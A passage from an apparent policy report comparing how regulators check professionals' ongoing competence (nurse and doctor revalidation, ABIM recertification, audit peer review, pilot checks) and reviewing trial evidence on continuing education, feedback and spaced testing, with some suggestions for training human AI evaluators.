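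NMC (2026) proposed in July to double the number of people it verifies and to select all of them at random. If the present sample were entirely random, a nurse with false records would have about a 3 percent chance of selection over three renewals, or nine years. Doubling the sample would raise that to about 5 percent. A fully random sample would give the regulator a better estimate of how many applications are wrong, but it would end the extra checks on nurses without regular appraisals, whose confirmers may know least about their work.

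The proposals would also give confirmers and discussion partners a larger role and grant automatic 12-week extensions to nurses with a valid reason. The NMC planned to consult on them from September to December 2026. According to the NMC's *Code and revalidation survey set to close with more than 13,500 responses* (2025), the new process is due in autumn 2027, so the current rules still apply.

A larger sample helps only if staff do the checks. Nurses must also declare their health and character when they revalidate, and the NMC has admitted that for 12 years it failed to fully assess all these declarations. The failure came to light when a staff member raised it.

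### Sign-off by a responsible officer

British doctors revalidate every five years with their regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC). Most have a "responsible officer", typically a senior doctor in the organisation where they work. According to the GMC, regulations from 2010 give this officer a legal duty to make recommendations about revalidation.

Each doctor has a yearly appraisal covering all of their work, not only their main job. They bring evidence of continuing education and quality improvement, feedback from patients and colleagues, complaints and compliments, and any significant events, and they must show that they have reflected on it. The responsible officer also sees information that the doctor did not choose, such as the employer's records and reports from other places where the doctor has worked. The GMC's *Guidance for doctors* requires the officer to consider, among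 other things, outstanding concerns about the doctor's practice. The process therefore checks British doctors' performance, although the officer relies mostly on other people's reports.

At the end of the five years, the officer recommends that the GMC revalidate the doctor, defer the decision, or treat the doctor as not engaging with the process. A recommendation to revalidate is a formal declaration that the doctor is up to date and fit to practise, which a nurse's confirmer does not have to make. Doctors in training have an annual review instead of the usual appraisal. They can revalidate even if they have not progressed in their training, as long as they are fit to practise at their current level.

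Deferral is for doctors who are taking part but whose evidence is incomplete, for example because of illness, parental leave or an unfinished local investigation. It lasts between 120 and 365 days. The officer and doctor should agree on what is missing and when the doctor will provide it. The doctor keeps the licence in the meantime, and the GMC does not publish the deferral. If the doctor misses the new date, the GMC usually treats that as non-engagement.

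Officers can recommend non-engagement only after they have given the doctor enough support and tried every reasonable local remedy. The doctor then has 28 days to respond, and another 28 days to appeal if the GMC decides to withdraw the licence. The GMC does not withdraw the licence until any appeal is over. A doctor whose licence is withdrawn can still stay on the register.

The GMC received 43,824 recommendations in 2025, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2026). It revalidated 37,177 doctors, approved 5,648 deferrals and withdrew 1,319 licences for failure to revalidate. These withdrawals are separate from the disciplinary hearings at which doctors can lose their registration, so they are not a count of incompetent doctors. Some of the 1,319 doctors had probably stopped practising or moved abroad, since doctors can rarely keep a licence on evidence mainly from overseas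 work.

The GMC decided 99 percent of cases within five working days. Its own checks include whether the recommendation came from the right officer, whether the doctor is under investigation and whether the doctor has paid the annual fee. The GMC could not reassess five years of medical practice in that time, so most decisions depend on the responsible officer's judgement.

Most of the cost therefore falls on employers, who need appraisers, records and a senior doctor for each decision. Doctors have to give up time, and a few choose to leave instead. In *Doctors*, a written answer to Parliament, health minister Merron (2026) reported that 11.1 percent of the doctors who gave up their licence or registration in 2024 cited revalidation requirements as the reason, while 13.2 percent cited retirement.

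Doctors without a responsible officer, or an approved substitute, send the GMC annual returns and take an assessment. A freelance AI evaluator would be in a similar position, because nobody senior would see enough of their work to vouch for it. The GMC began regulating physician associates, who assist doctors, in December 2024, but has yet to work out how recommendations for them will operate. A regulator can therefore start registering members of a new occupation before it has decided how to renew their registration.

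### Re-examination

American specialty boards test what doctors know. A doctor who loses a specialty certificate can still legally practise, though many hospitals and insurers require one. In 1990, the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) introduced a recertification examination that doctors would take every ten years. In early 2022 it added an alternative, the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, which Fierce Healthcare's *ABIM* describes as a response to doctors who wanted more flexibility.

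The ten-year examination has up to 240 questions and takes eight to ten hours in one day at an approved test centre. Under the alternative, doctors get 30 questions every quarter for five years and can answer them anywhere with an internet connection. They have five minutes per question, plus a reserve of 30 minutes a year. According to ABIM's *Your Assessment Options*, doctors must open 500 of the 600 questions to meet the participation requirement.

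The quarterly questions can take more time in total than the examination. At five minutes each, 600 questions take 50 hours over five years, or 100 hours over a decade, compared with at most ten hours for the examination, excluding revision and travel. Even so, 85 percent of doctors due for assessment in 2026 chose the quarterly questions, according to ABIM. In 2022 and 2023, doctors used them to maintain about 79 percent of certificates.

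According to The Rheumatologist, doctors taking the assessment may consult anything they would use in clinical practice except other people. After each question they immediately see the correct answer, the reasoning and references. They get updated score reports every quarter after the first year, but they do not pass or fail until the end of the five years. At a public meeting, ABIM's leaders would not say how many correct answers a doctor needs to pass.

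Each correct answer also earns 0.2 points toward ABIM's requirement for continuing education and similar activities. Doctors need 100 points every five years, so 500 correct answers out of 600 would be enough without any courses. Doctors who know more therefore need fewer points from other activities.

ABIM's *Meeting the Assessment Requirement* gives a doctor who fails the assessment a year's grace, during which ABIM still reports them as certified and they must take the long examination. If they fail it or do not attempt it, ABIM reports them as not certified. A doctor whose knowledge lapsed soon after starting the quarterly questions could therefore remain certified for nearly six years. Under the ten-year examination, that period could be nearly eleven years.

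Quarterly questions also let the board ask about a new treatment within months, which would be useful in a field that changes as fast as AI testing. But a doctor answering at home could ask a colleague, so the results depend more on the doctor's honesty than results from a test centre do. Neither format shows whether the doctor listens to patients or notices an abnormal result at the end of a long shift.

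### Inspecting the work itself

American accountants face checks on their audits as well as their course certificates. Most states require firms that perform audits to undergo peer review, normally every three years. The firm hires a reviewer from another accounting firm, who studies its procedures, selects a sample of its completed engagements and reads the files to see whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The reviewer then gives the firm a rating of pass, pass with deficiencies or fail.

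A firm with a poor rating usually has to take corrective action, such as extra training or having an outsider check its reports before it issues them. A firm that refuses to cooperate can be expelled from the peer-review programme, which in many states puts its licence at risk. AICPA standards that took effect in December 2025 require firms to identify the main risks to the quality of their work and design controls for them, and reviewers must now also examine how firms do this. One weakness of peer review is that firms choose and pay reviewers who work in the same profession and may one day need a review themselves.

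Auditors of companies listed on American stock markets also answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its own staff inspect firms every year if they have more than 100 such clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. Inspectors choose audits, often the riskier ones, then read the working papers and question the auditors who did them. The firms do not pick their inspectors or pay them directly, and fees on listed companies and broker-dealers cover most of the cost.

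The PCAOB publishes a report on each firm that describes any audits in which the firm had too little evidence for its opinion. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay private if it fixes the problems within 12 months. An inspection does not renew anyone's licence, but the PCAOB can open a separate disciplinary case and fine auditors or bar them from auditing listed companies. Inspectors see only some of a firm's audits, and often only parts of those, so they can miss a weak auditor at a competent firm.

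American airlines check each pilot individually under the Federal Aviation Administration's standard rules. A captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months and, within every six months, complete either another check or an approved simulator course. Other pilots need checks or training less often. An examiner watches the pilot handle situations too dangerous to stage in a real aircraft, such as an engine failure during take-off.

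A pilot who gets a manoeuvre wrong can receive extra training during the session and try again. If the pilot still cannot perform it, the airline must not let them fly passengers until they pass a new check, however many hours of training they have logged. These checks are expensive because they take up examiners' and pilots' time and use simulators that cost millions of dollars. They also depend on agreement about what a pilot should do when an engine fails. AI evaluators largely lack such agreement about their own work.

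Pilots know when a simulator check is coming and can practise for it, so the check shows what they can do when prepared. Captains therefore also need a yearly line check, in which an examiner sits in the cockpit on an ordinary flight.

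## What controlled trials show about continuing education

A pilot who passes a simulator check may have learned from the airline's training or may have been a good pilot already. To find out whether the training made the difference, researchers have to compare people who had it with similar people who did not. Randomised trials assign people to a course by chance, so the groups are alike on average at the start. Most of the trial evidence on continuing education comes from health care, where patients' records show what doctors and nurses did afterwards.

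### How much courses change practice

Cochrane is an international organisation that publishes reviews pooling the results of medical research. Its 2021 review *Continuing education meetings and workshops*, led by Louise Forsetlund, covers 215 trials with more than 28,000 health professionals, most of them doctors. The participants attended lectures, seminars, workshops or longer courses, and researchers typically measured how often they then followed a recommended practice.

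In 65 comparisons between a course and no course, the median improvement was 4 percentage points. For example, doctors who order a recommended test in 50 of every 100 cases that call for it would order it in 54 after a typical course. The average improvement was higher, at 6.8 points, because some courses had much larger effects than others.

A quarter of the comparisons showed a gain of 13 points or more, and another quarter showed 0.3 points or less. The narrow 95 percent confidence interval, 6.6 to 7.0 points, reflects uncertainty about the average gain, not how much courses differ. A body that approves a course because courses work on average could be approving a very good course or a useless one.

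Patients' outcomes improved less than the figures for doctors' behaviour might suggest. The median improvement was 0.1 percentage points, or one more patient in 1,000, although the average was 3.3 points. Some difference is to be expected, since a doctor can prescribe the right drug to a patient who never takes it. An earlier version of the review, *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (Forsetlund, Bjørndal and colleagues, 2009), describes a long-standing view that continuing education affects competence most, performance less and patients' health least.

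Cochrane rates the certainty of these findings as moderate. The Norwegian nursing journal Sykepleien explains that the reviewers lowered the rating because most trials had an unclear risk of bias. They did not lower it further for the wide variation in results, which they had expected from such different courses. They also excluded trials with a high risk of bias from the main analysis, and those trials tended to report larger effects.

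The reviewers think more trials comparing courses with no courses are unlikely to change the result, so they will not update that comparison. Their searches ended in November 2016, before the pandemic moved much professional teaching online.

Improvements tended to be larger when the course was short, attendance was good, respected colleagues did the teaching and the professionals had been performing poorly. Courses also seemed better at getting people to do more of something than less of it, and at changing simple behaviour than complex behaviour. In the 2009 version, the effect on complex behaviour was practically zero (−0.3 points).

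These patterns come from comparing one trial with another, so they are much weaker evidence than the trials themselves. Cochrane examined 22 possible explanations one at a time, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about one would look important by chance. Some results are also odd, such as that courses with skills training seemed to do worse. Practising a skill is unlikely to make doctors worse at it, so organisers probably add skills training when the task is hard.

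The trials provide almost no evidence on how many hours of continuing education professionals need. Apart from trials comparing lectures with interactive sessions, Cochrane found at most three that compared course formats or lengths, and the largest involved 113 professionals. This evidence cannot justify requiring 80 hours over two years instead of 30.

### Lectures and interactive sessions

For about a decade, reviewers thought that lectures did not change what doctors do. *Impact of formal continuing medical education* (1999) reviewed the 14 good trials then available. Seven gave enough data to calculate an effect size (the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary). The overall effect was 0.34, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.97, so there may have been no effect. Sessions that were interactive, or that mixed interaction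 with lectures, had an effect of 0.67, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.45.

The 1999 review concluded that interactive sessions could change practice and that lectures did not appear to. The confidence interval for the effect of interactive sessions barely excluded zero, and the conclusion about lectures rested on a failure to detect an effect in a handful of trials.

Forsetlund and colleagues' 2009 review of 81 trials instead found that lectures improved practice by a median of 6.9 points, purely interactive sessions by 3.0, and a mixture of the two by 13.6. *Effective in-service training design and delivery*, a review of training for health workers, however, cites a 2007 analysis of 31 studies by Mansouri and Lockyer, who found larger effects when teaching was interactive, used several methods and was designed for a small group of doctors from one specialty.

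In Cochrane's 2021 update, lectures were associated with larger improvements than interactive sessions, the reverse of the original finding. But very few trials had assigned people to one or the other, and organisers may choose workshops for harder subjects, which would make workshops look worse than they are. Three of the trials that compared the two directly, with 370 professionals in total, measured whether people followed a recommended practice, and Cochrane rates the certainty of that comparison as very low. "Interactive" can also mean anything from a few questions at the end of a talk to a day of supervised practice.

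Little trial evidence supports rules that favour learning with others, such as the 20 participatory hours required of British nurses or the limit on self-study for engineers in Texas. Such rules may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as bringing isolated practitioners into contact with colleagues who might notice a problem.

### Measuring people's work and telling them the result

Audit and feedback is an alternative to teaching. Someone measures a professional's work over a period, compares it with a standard or with colleagues' work, and gives the professional the result. A family doctor might learn, for example, that she prescribes antibiotics for sore throats twice as often as the best performers in her area.

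Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026) covers 292 randomised trials. In 81 percent of them the recipients were doctors, and the most common targets were prescribing and test ordering. The evidence runs only to June 2020. The main figures match those in Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues' *Audit and feedback*, published in March 2025.

| Comparison with no such intervention | Median improvement | Middle half of results | Average improvement |
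| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Courses: following recommended practice | 4.0 points | 0.3 to 13.0 | 6.8 points |
| Courses: patients' outcomes | 0.1 points | 0.0 to 4.0 | 3.3 points |
| Audit and feedback: following recommended practice | 2.7 points | 0.0 to 8.6 | 6.2 points |

Courses and feedback have effects of about the same size, but the figures do not show which is better, because they come from different trials with different starting points. The two also overlap, since more than half of the groups in the feedback trials received some education.

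Feedback seemed to work best when it covered the individual's own work instead of the team's, came from a respected colleague the person already knew, and included a specific plan for improvement. Effects were also larger when feedback compared people with top performers, but not when it compared them with the average. As with courses, people who started out performing poorly improved more. Most of this evidence again comes from comparing different trials, but a few trials tested features directly, and they support showing people how they compare with their peers and directing their attention to the most important problems.

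Repeated feedback went with smaller effects, which the reviewers had not expected. Perhaps organisers repeat it when a problem is stubborn.

The AMA's performance improvement activities, in which doctors measure their own practice before and after a change, are a form of audit and feedback. The trials suggest they are worth offering, but doctors who picked an area where they already did well would gain little.

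### Tests that help people remember

Taking a test helps people remember material, though most regulators treat tests as a check on learning. In *Test-enhanced learning* (2006), students either studied material repeatedly or took tests on it. Those who restudied remembered more after five minutes, but those who took tests remembered substantially more after two days or a week, even though restudying had made students more confident that they would remember.

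Testing also helps doctors remember what they have been taught. In one trial, 40 residents (doctors training in a specialty) attended a teaching session on two neurological conditions. Each resident then took three short-answer tests with feedback on one condition, and read a review sheet containing the same information as the test answers three times for the other. About six months later, residents scored 39 percent on the condition they had been tested on and 26 percent on the one they had reread. Scores were half again as high with testing, but residents still could not answer most of the questions.

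Residents are younger than most people who take continuing education and more used to exams. *The effects of test-enhanced learning on long-term retention* describes a similar trial in ordinary courses at the American Academy of Neurology's annual meeting. The courses alone produced lasting gains in knowledge, and repeated quizzes afterwards significantly increased retention.

*The Effect of Spaced Repetition on Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2024) reports a much larger trial, which used the American Board of Family Medicine's quarterly self-assessment questions. Researchers randomly assigned 26,258 family doctors and residents to a control group or to one of five groups that saw six of their earlier questions again, once or twice, over the following quarters. The researchers gave priority to questions that a doctor had answered wrongly but with confidence, since doctors are unlikely to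 look up something they think they know.

In the sixth quarter, doctors in the repetition groups answered 58 percent of questions correctly, compared with 43 percent in the control group. In the second quarter of 2023, more than a year after the repetitions had ended, everyone received rewritten versions of the questions. The repetition groups again scored 58 percent, but the control group scored 52 percent, so the advantage had shrunk from about 15 percentage points to six. Some of the original advantage may have come from recognising the questions, and some of the learning may have faded.

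Doctors scored 60 percent on the rewritten questions after two repetitions and 56 percent after one. Which of the researchers' repetition strategies a doctor received made no meaningful difference. These gains took little extra effort, because doctors were already answering quarterly questions. But Price, Wang and colleagues (2022) noted in *Spaced Repetition in a Cohort of Practicing Physicians* that most American specialty boards with regular online questions had not yet used repetition systematically.

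In *Spaced Digital Education for Health Professionals*, Martinengo, Ng and colleagues pooled 23 trials of online teaching or simulation that repeated material at intervals. Compared with online teaching delivered all at once, spaced online teaching improved knowledge by 0.32 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person in the spaced group would do better than about 63 percent of the other group. The effect on clinical behaviour was 0.67 standard deviations, but only three trials contributed to that estimate. The quality of the evidence is also hard to judge, because the abstract lists 19 of the 23 trials as having unclear or high risk of bias, while the detailed table lists only 12.

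The best individual trials measured what clinicians did. In one that Martinengo and colleagues describe, spaced online education improved clinicians' decisions about prostate cancer screening, and the improvement lasted through 72 weeks of follow-up. In another, paediatric clinicians who took a spaced course on constipation referred fewer children to specialists, but emergency and urgent-care visits for constipation did not fall.

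Effects on patients' health seem small here too. *Serious Gaming and Gamification Education in Health Professions* reports a trial in which primary care doctors learned about high blood pressure through an online game or from online posts. Patients of the doctors who played the game got their blood pressure under control in 117 days instead of 125, a difference that may not matter much to a patient. The difference was significant only among patients already taking medication.

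Repetition may achieve less without a test. In *Spaced education in medical residents*, researchers emailed residents (doctors in training) reminders of key clinical points, then quizzed them on those points and on others the emails had not repeated. First-year residents made fewer mistakes on the repeated points, but more senior residents did no better on them. Perhaps the emails restated the points without making residents recall them.

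Learners' confidence is a poor guide to whether continuing education works. Almanac's *Spaced Repetition Enhances Self-Rated Learning Confidence* (2025) summarises an analysis of 16,751 family doctors, whose confidence rose after they saw questions again. The summary describes this as a sign that doctors became better at judging what they know. But the analysis focused on questions that doctors first got wrong and later got right, so it cannot show whether they also became more confident in answers that were still wrong.

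### Would a legal requirement have the same effect?

These trials compare people who received some teaching or feedback with people who did not, generally among professionals or workplaces that had agreed to take part. A legal requirement also applies to people who would never have volunteered, and to many who would have taken courses anyway. It can only change the practice of those whose learning it changes. Roughly:

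effect of a requirement = share of practitioners who attend only because of it × effect of the courses on them

If 80 percent of doctors would have taken a course voluntarily, and the course changes four decisions in 100, requiring it changes 0.8 decisions in 100 across the profession. This assumes that reluctant doctors learn as much as willing ones. They might learn more, since people who performed poorly beforehand improved most in both Cochrane reviews. That finding partly answers Mueller's objection that compulsion would bring poor performers to sessions without making them better doctors. But most of the poor performers in the trials had agreed to take part, and doctors who resent a course may not pay attention.

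Researchers usually design a trial course around a known gap between what professionals do and what they should do, then measure whether that gap closes. Under most hour requirements, by contrast, practitioners choose their own courses and may choose subjects they already know. Trials may also overstate how much a course helps over the years a licence has to last by measuring results too soon, since longer follow-up was associated with smaller effects.

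An hour requirement can be useful only if some courses work, and the trials show that some can. Evidence on the requirements themselves comes mainly from comparing places or periods with and without them.

### Which findings might apply to AI evaluators

Most of these trials had an agreed right answer, such as ordering a test or prescribing a particular drug. AI evaluators often lack one, so the findings most likely to apply to them are those about how people learn, which depend least on the subject.

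The best candidate for a continuing-education method is practice at recalling things, spread over time and followed by feedback. It has worked for students, residents and experienced doctors, and it seems to help with more than memorised facts. Butler's *Repeated testing produces superior transfer of learning relative to repeated studying* reports four experiments in which people read prose passages and then restudied them or took tests on them. Taking tests left them better able to apply what they had read to new questions a week later.

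A course on statistical errors in AI testing could continue with a short case every few weeks. Each would present a different flawed evaluation, and evaluators would try to find the flaw before reading an explanation. According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, people generally learn easily confused topics better when teachers mix them. The cases could therefore mix tasks that models failed with tasks they completed but faulty scoring software marked as failures, since the results can look identical.

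The timing of reminders could follow a rule of thumb that Martinengo and colleagues take from educational research, that the ideal interval is around 10 percent of the time someone needs to remember the material. An evaluator who needs to remember a method for a year would revisit it after about five weeks. The research behind this rule mostly concerns tasks such as learning vocabulary. Reminders about an obsolete method would also do harm.

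Feedback on people's work should also help where someone knows the right answer. A certifying body could give evaluators a model with a planted flaw, tell them what they missed and show them how the best performers found it. The exercise would test their proficiency as well as teach them. Feedback is less useful when the evaluator and the assessor are equally unsure whether a model is safe.

Courses alone can probably teach simple habits, such as recording exactly which version of a model was tested. There is much less reason to expect them to improve complex judgements, such as recognising when the evidence does not support a conclusion, an ability Kalkar and colleagues want in experienced evaluators. The nearest skill that doctors learn is critical appraisal, or judging how far to trust a piece of research. *What Are the Effects of Teaching Evidence-Based Health Care (EBHC)?*, an overview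 of reviews, cites four good or moderately good reviews that found improvements in knowledge of critical appraisal. None of the reviews it covers found studies of whether this changed what people did at work. A related skill, asking answerable clinical questions, improved in most of the few available studies, but in the one that checked a year later, the improvement had gone.

AI organisations could run their own trials by training a random half of their evaluators and then having everyone examine the same flawed models. Such trials would struggle to detect an effect as small as the typical one in medicine. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 54 correct decisions in 100, a trial would need about 2,450 independent decisions in each group, which would be hard to collect in such a small occupation. Detecting a 13-point improvement would take only about 230 in each group.

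## What studies of mandates and recertification show

Researchers have to compare practitioners who face a requirement with others who do not, because licensing authorities do not assign requirements at random. The groups may differ in other ways, which makes this evidence weaker than a good randomized trial. Nearly all of the evidence concerns doctors.

### Whether doctors get worse with time

Recertification makes most sense if practitioners' competence declines when nobody checks it. In *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or care varied with their age or years in practice. In 32 of them, more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome. In another 13, they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. Only one evaluation found that they did better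 on every outcome.

The results were most consistent for knowledge, where all 12 studies favoured younger or more recently trained doctors. In one, doctors under 40 were more likely to know which heart-attack treatments improved survival and less likely to believe in treatments that research had discredited. Only seven studies measured patients' health. The strongest covered 39,007 heart-attack patients and found that mortality was 0.5 percent higher for every year since the doctor had left medical school, though the margin of error just includes zero.

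Comparing older and younger doctors at one point in time does not show that anyone declined. An older doctor who doesn't know about a new drug may have failed to keep up, or may have had weaker training to begin with. Choudhry and colleagues also did not pool the results, because the studies measured such different things. Their review counts how many studies point each way but does not estimate the size of any decline.

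Later research has found a different pattern. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covers 63 evaluations published after the earlier review's search ended. Experience was at least partly associated with better care in 43 percent of them, with worse care in 22 percent, and with neither in 35 percent. Experienced doctors did better mainly on measures of safety, particularly in surgery. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, found a similar split in 17 studies of 7.3 million patients. Older surgeons' patients were generally less likely to die, although the results were inconsistent. The few studies of non-surgical care favoured younger doctors. All 17 studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

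These reviews are compatible if surgical skill improves with practice while knowledge of recent research goes out of date. That would support periodic checks of what practitioners know more than checks of everything they do. Doctors in the later studies may also have kept up better than their predecessors, perhaps partly because more states had begun to require continuing education.

### Whether doctors know what they need to learn

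Letting practitioners choose their own courses works well only if they know where they are weak. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure, such as an examination or an observed task. Of the 20 comparisons in these studies, seven showed a positive relationship, and the other 13 showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one.

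In one study, 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants injected a model of a knee. Those who were more confident tended to do worse, although the correlation was weak (−0.25). In another, 17 British family doctors with extra training in children's palliative care recognised gaps in their biomedical knowledge but missed eight of their 11 most important learning needs, in areas such as ethics and communication. Several studies found that the least skilled doctors judged themselves least accurately.

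Many of these studies were small, and eight of the 17 included only doctors in training. Only one mentioned keeping the outside assessors unaware of how the doctors had rated themselves. Some of the apparent overconfidence among weak performers must also be statistical, because a group with very low test scores will include people who had a bad day and would usually have scored closer to their own prediction. Doctors did better at judging some specific abilities, such as recognising smallpox.

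Despite these weaknesses, the review is a good reason not to let practitioners choose all of their continuing education unaided. A doctor who is unaware of a gap will not look for a course to fill it, and requiring more hours will not help. An outside test could reveal the gap before the doctor chooses courses.

### Doctors exempt from recertification

The best evidence on recertification comes from a rule change at the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM). In 1990, the ABIM introduced ten-year recertification but let doctors who already held lifelong certificates keep them. As a result, doctors who had certified in 1991 had to recertify by 2001, while those who had certified in 1989 did not.

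Doctors on either side of the cut-off date had trained at almost the same time and practiced for almost as long. Whether they faced the requirement depended on when they certified, which has little to do with how good they were. This makes the comparison fairer than one between doctors who chose to recertify and doctors who did not, since conscientious doctors may be more likely to recertify by choice.

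Gray and colleagues (2014), in *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement*, compared 956 general internists who had certified in 1991 with 974 who had certified in 1989. They counted hospital admissions that better outpatient care might have prevented, along with the cost of care, among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Since the groups could have differed slightly from the start, the researchers compared changes over time:

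effect of the requirement = change among doctors who had to recertify − change among exempt doctors

| Outcome and group | 1999–2000 | 2002–2005 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly admissions per 1,000 patients, required to recertify | 37.9 | 61.8 | +23.9 |
| Yearly admissions per 1,000 patients, exempt | 37.0 | 61.4 | +24.4 |
| Yearly cost per patient, required to recertify | $5,157 | $7,633 | +$2,476 |
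| Yearly cost per patient, exempt | $5,133 | $7,793 | +$2,660 |

Admissions rose steeply in both groups, probably because the patients were getting older. Simple subtraction gives 0.5 fewer admissions per 1,000 patients and a saving of $184 per patient among doctors who had to recertify. In the researchers' full statistical model, the difference was 0.1 more admissions per 1,000 (95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more), and the saving was $167, or 2.5 percent of the average cost (interval from about $64 to $271).

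The requirement therefore had no detectable effect on admissions, and probably prevented no more than about 3 percent of them, if any. But admissions depend on many things that a doctor cannot control, and a doctor could improve in ways that don't affect them. In *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014), an interview about the study, the researchers accepted that their results neither supported nor ruled out an effect on quality.

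The reason for the saving is unclear. Doctors who had to recertify may have ordered fewer unnecessary tests, or they may have provided less care of every kind. With about 88 patients per doctor in the sample, a saving of $167 per patient comes to about $14,700 per doctor a year, which could outweigh the cost of the examination. Gray worked for ABIM, as MDedge noted, so the board had an interest in the result.

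The comparison may also understate the effect of recertifying on the doctors who complete it, because exempt doctors could recertify voluntarily and some of those who had to recertify let their certificates lapse instead. The comparison measures the effect of imposing the requirement, which is what a certifying body must decide whether to do.

A smaller study in the same issue of the medical journal JAMA, *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, compared 71 internists who had time-limited certificates with 34 whose certificates did not expire, at four veterans' medical centres in 2012–2013. Hayes, Jackson and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on any of ten measures of primary care, such as how many patients with diabetes had their blood pressure under control.

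The study covered 68,213 patients but only 105 doctors, so it could easily have missed real differences. For example, the odds that a patient took aspirin after a heart attack could have been from 42 percent lower to 68 percent higher with a doctor whose certificate was time-limited. Doctors with lifelong certificates had also been in practice longer. The researchers adjusted for years since certification, but the year of certification also determined who was exempt from recertifying, so the effects of experience and exemption are hard to separate.

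Both studies concern the original ten-year programme, so they cannot show whether the quarterly questions that ABIM introduced in 2022 work better. They also do not isolate the effect of the examination, because the programme required self-assessment and work on improving the doctor's own practice as well.

### Examination scores and lapsed certificates

Doctors who score well on certification examinations seem to provide somewhat better care. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a 2008 study by Holmboe that divided doctors into four groups by their recertification scores. Patients of the top group were 17 percent more likely to receive all three recommended elements of diabetes care, and the women among them were 14 percent more likely to be referred for a screening mammogram. The groups did not differ in cholesterol testing for patients with heart disease.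 Even doctors who scored above 600 provided all three elements of diabetes care only 40 percent of the time.

A doctor's knowledge only partly determines the quality of care. In a second study in the review, by Hess, a statistical model that included examination scores explained 13 percent of the variation in the quality of diabetes care. Much of the rest may depend on where a doctor works. *Physician Clinical Knowledge, Practice Infrastructure, and Quality of Care* (2019), a study of 1,301 internists, found that well-organised practices provided better care only when their doctors had scored well on the recertification examination.

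The largest study of scores and patients' health concerns the examination that doctors take soon after training. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, examined half a million hospital stays under the care of nearly 7,000 newly trained doctors. Patients of doctors with higher scores were less likely to die or return to hospital, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). This is good evidence that the examination measures something that matters to patients, but it does not show that requiring doctors to retake it would improve care.

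*Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* compares 1,260 internists who first certified in 1991, according to whether they were still certified 20 years later. Those who had kept their certificates did better on a set of standard care measures, as Hui and Shroff (2018) report in *ABIM research suggests that doctors who maintain board certification provide better patient*. Age cannot explain the difference, because they had all certified in the same year. But the doctors or their employers had chosen whether to keep the certificate, and doctors who keep up with one professional obligation may keep up with others. The comparison around the 1990 cut-off largely avoids this problem, and it showed a difference only in cost.

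Studies of discipline have the same weakness. State medical boards disciplined 949 of nearly 48,000 general internists who had certified between 1990 and 2003. Those who passed the recertification examination within ten years had less than half the risk of discipline faced by those who did not, according to Diplomate Digest's *Physicians Who Participate in MOC Are Less Likely to Face Disciplinary Action* (2018). The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), the umbrella organisation for ABIM and other specialty boards, promotes the finding in *Research Shows Physicians Who Participate in Continuing Certification Are Less Likely* (2023), adding that higher scores went with a lower risk.

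A doctor with an addiction or a failing practice might miss the examination and also be disciplined by the state, without one causing the other. Only about 2 percent of these doctors faced discipline, so even if those who did not pass had twice the average risk, 96 percent of them would not have been disciplined. A missed examination may justify a closer look at someone's work, but it is poor evidence of misconduct.

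In *Physicians Passage of MOC Exam Linked to Fewer State Disciplinary Actions*, an interview about the discipline study, the researchers suggest that doctors with more current knowledge avoid mistakes that count as negligence, and disclose that they all work for ABIM. ABIM's staff have produced much of the research on recertification, partly because ABIM holds the examination data. Favourable results help ABIM defend the examination, but its staff have also published unfavourable ones, including the 2014 finding on hospital admissions. The evidence would still be more convincing if independent researchers could analyse the same data.

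### Places with and without required hours

This evidence on examinations does not show whether requiring hours of continuing education works. *State-mandated continuing medical education and the use of proven therapies* (Patel, Meine and colleagues, 2004) compared the treatment of heart-attack patients in American states that required continuing education with treatment in states that did not. It covered 134,609 patients admitted to hospital between 1994 and 1996.

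| Treatment | States requiring hours | Other states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aspirin on admission | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Treatment to reopen the blocked artery | 53.1% | 47.9% |
| Aspirin at discharge | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Beta-blockers at discharge | 53.6% | 55.3% |

Duke Health's *State-Required Continuing Medical Education Does Not Affect Heart Attack Care* (2004) reports that three of four treatment rates were nearly the same in states with and without requirements, and that the requirements were not associated with deaths within a year. Patients in states with requirements were more likely to receive treatment to reopen an artery, mainly because doctors there used more patented clot-dissolving drugs. Manufacturers were marketing these drugs heavily at the time, but had little reason to market aspirin and beta-blockers, which were older. Industry paid for 60 percent of the $1.5 billion spent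 on continuing medical education in the United States in 2002.

The required courses may therefore have changed practice mostly where a sponsor had a product to sell. The drugs worked, so patients may have benefited. But the study did not track which courses the doctors took, and a single difference among several comparisons could have other causes. States also differ in their hospitals and patients, which could hide a small benefit from the requirement or create a false one.

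Following states over time reduces this problem, because each state can be compared with itself. Vandergrift, Gray and Weng (2018), in *Do State Continuing Medical Education Requirements for Physicians Improve Clinical Knowledge*, did this with 19,563 general internists who took ABIM's recertification examination between 2006 and 2013. They calculated how much each doctor's score had changed since the first certification examination about ten years earlier. They then checked whether scores improved more after a state tightened its requirement than in states that did not change theirs.

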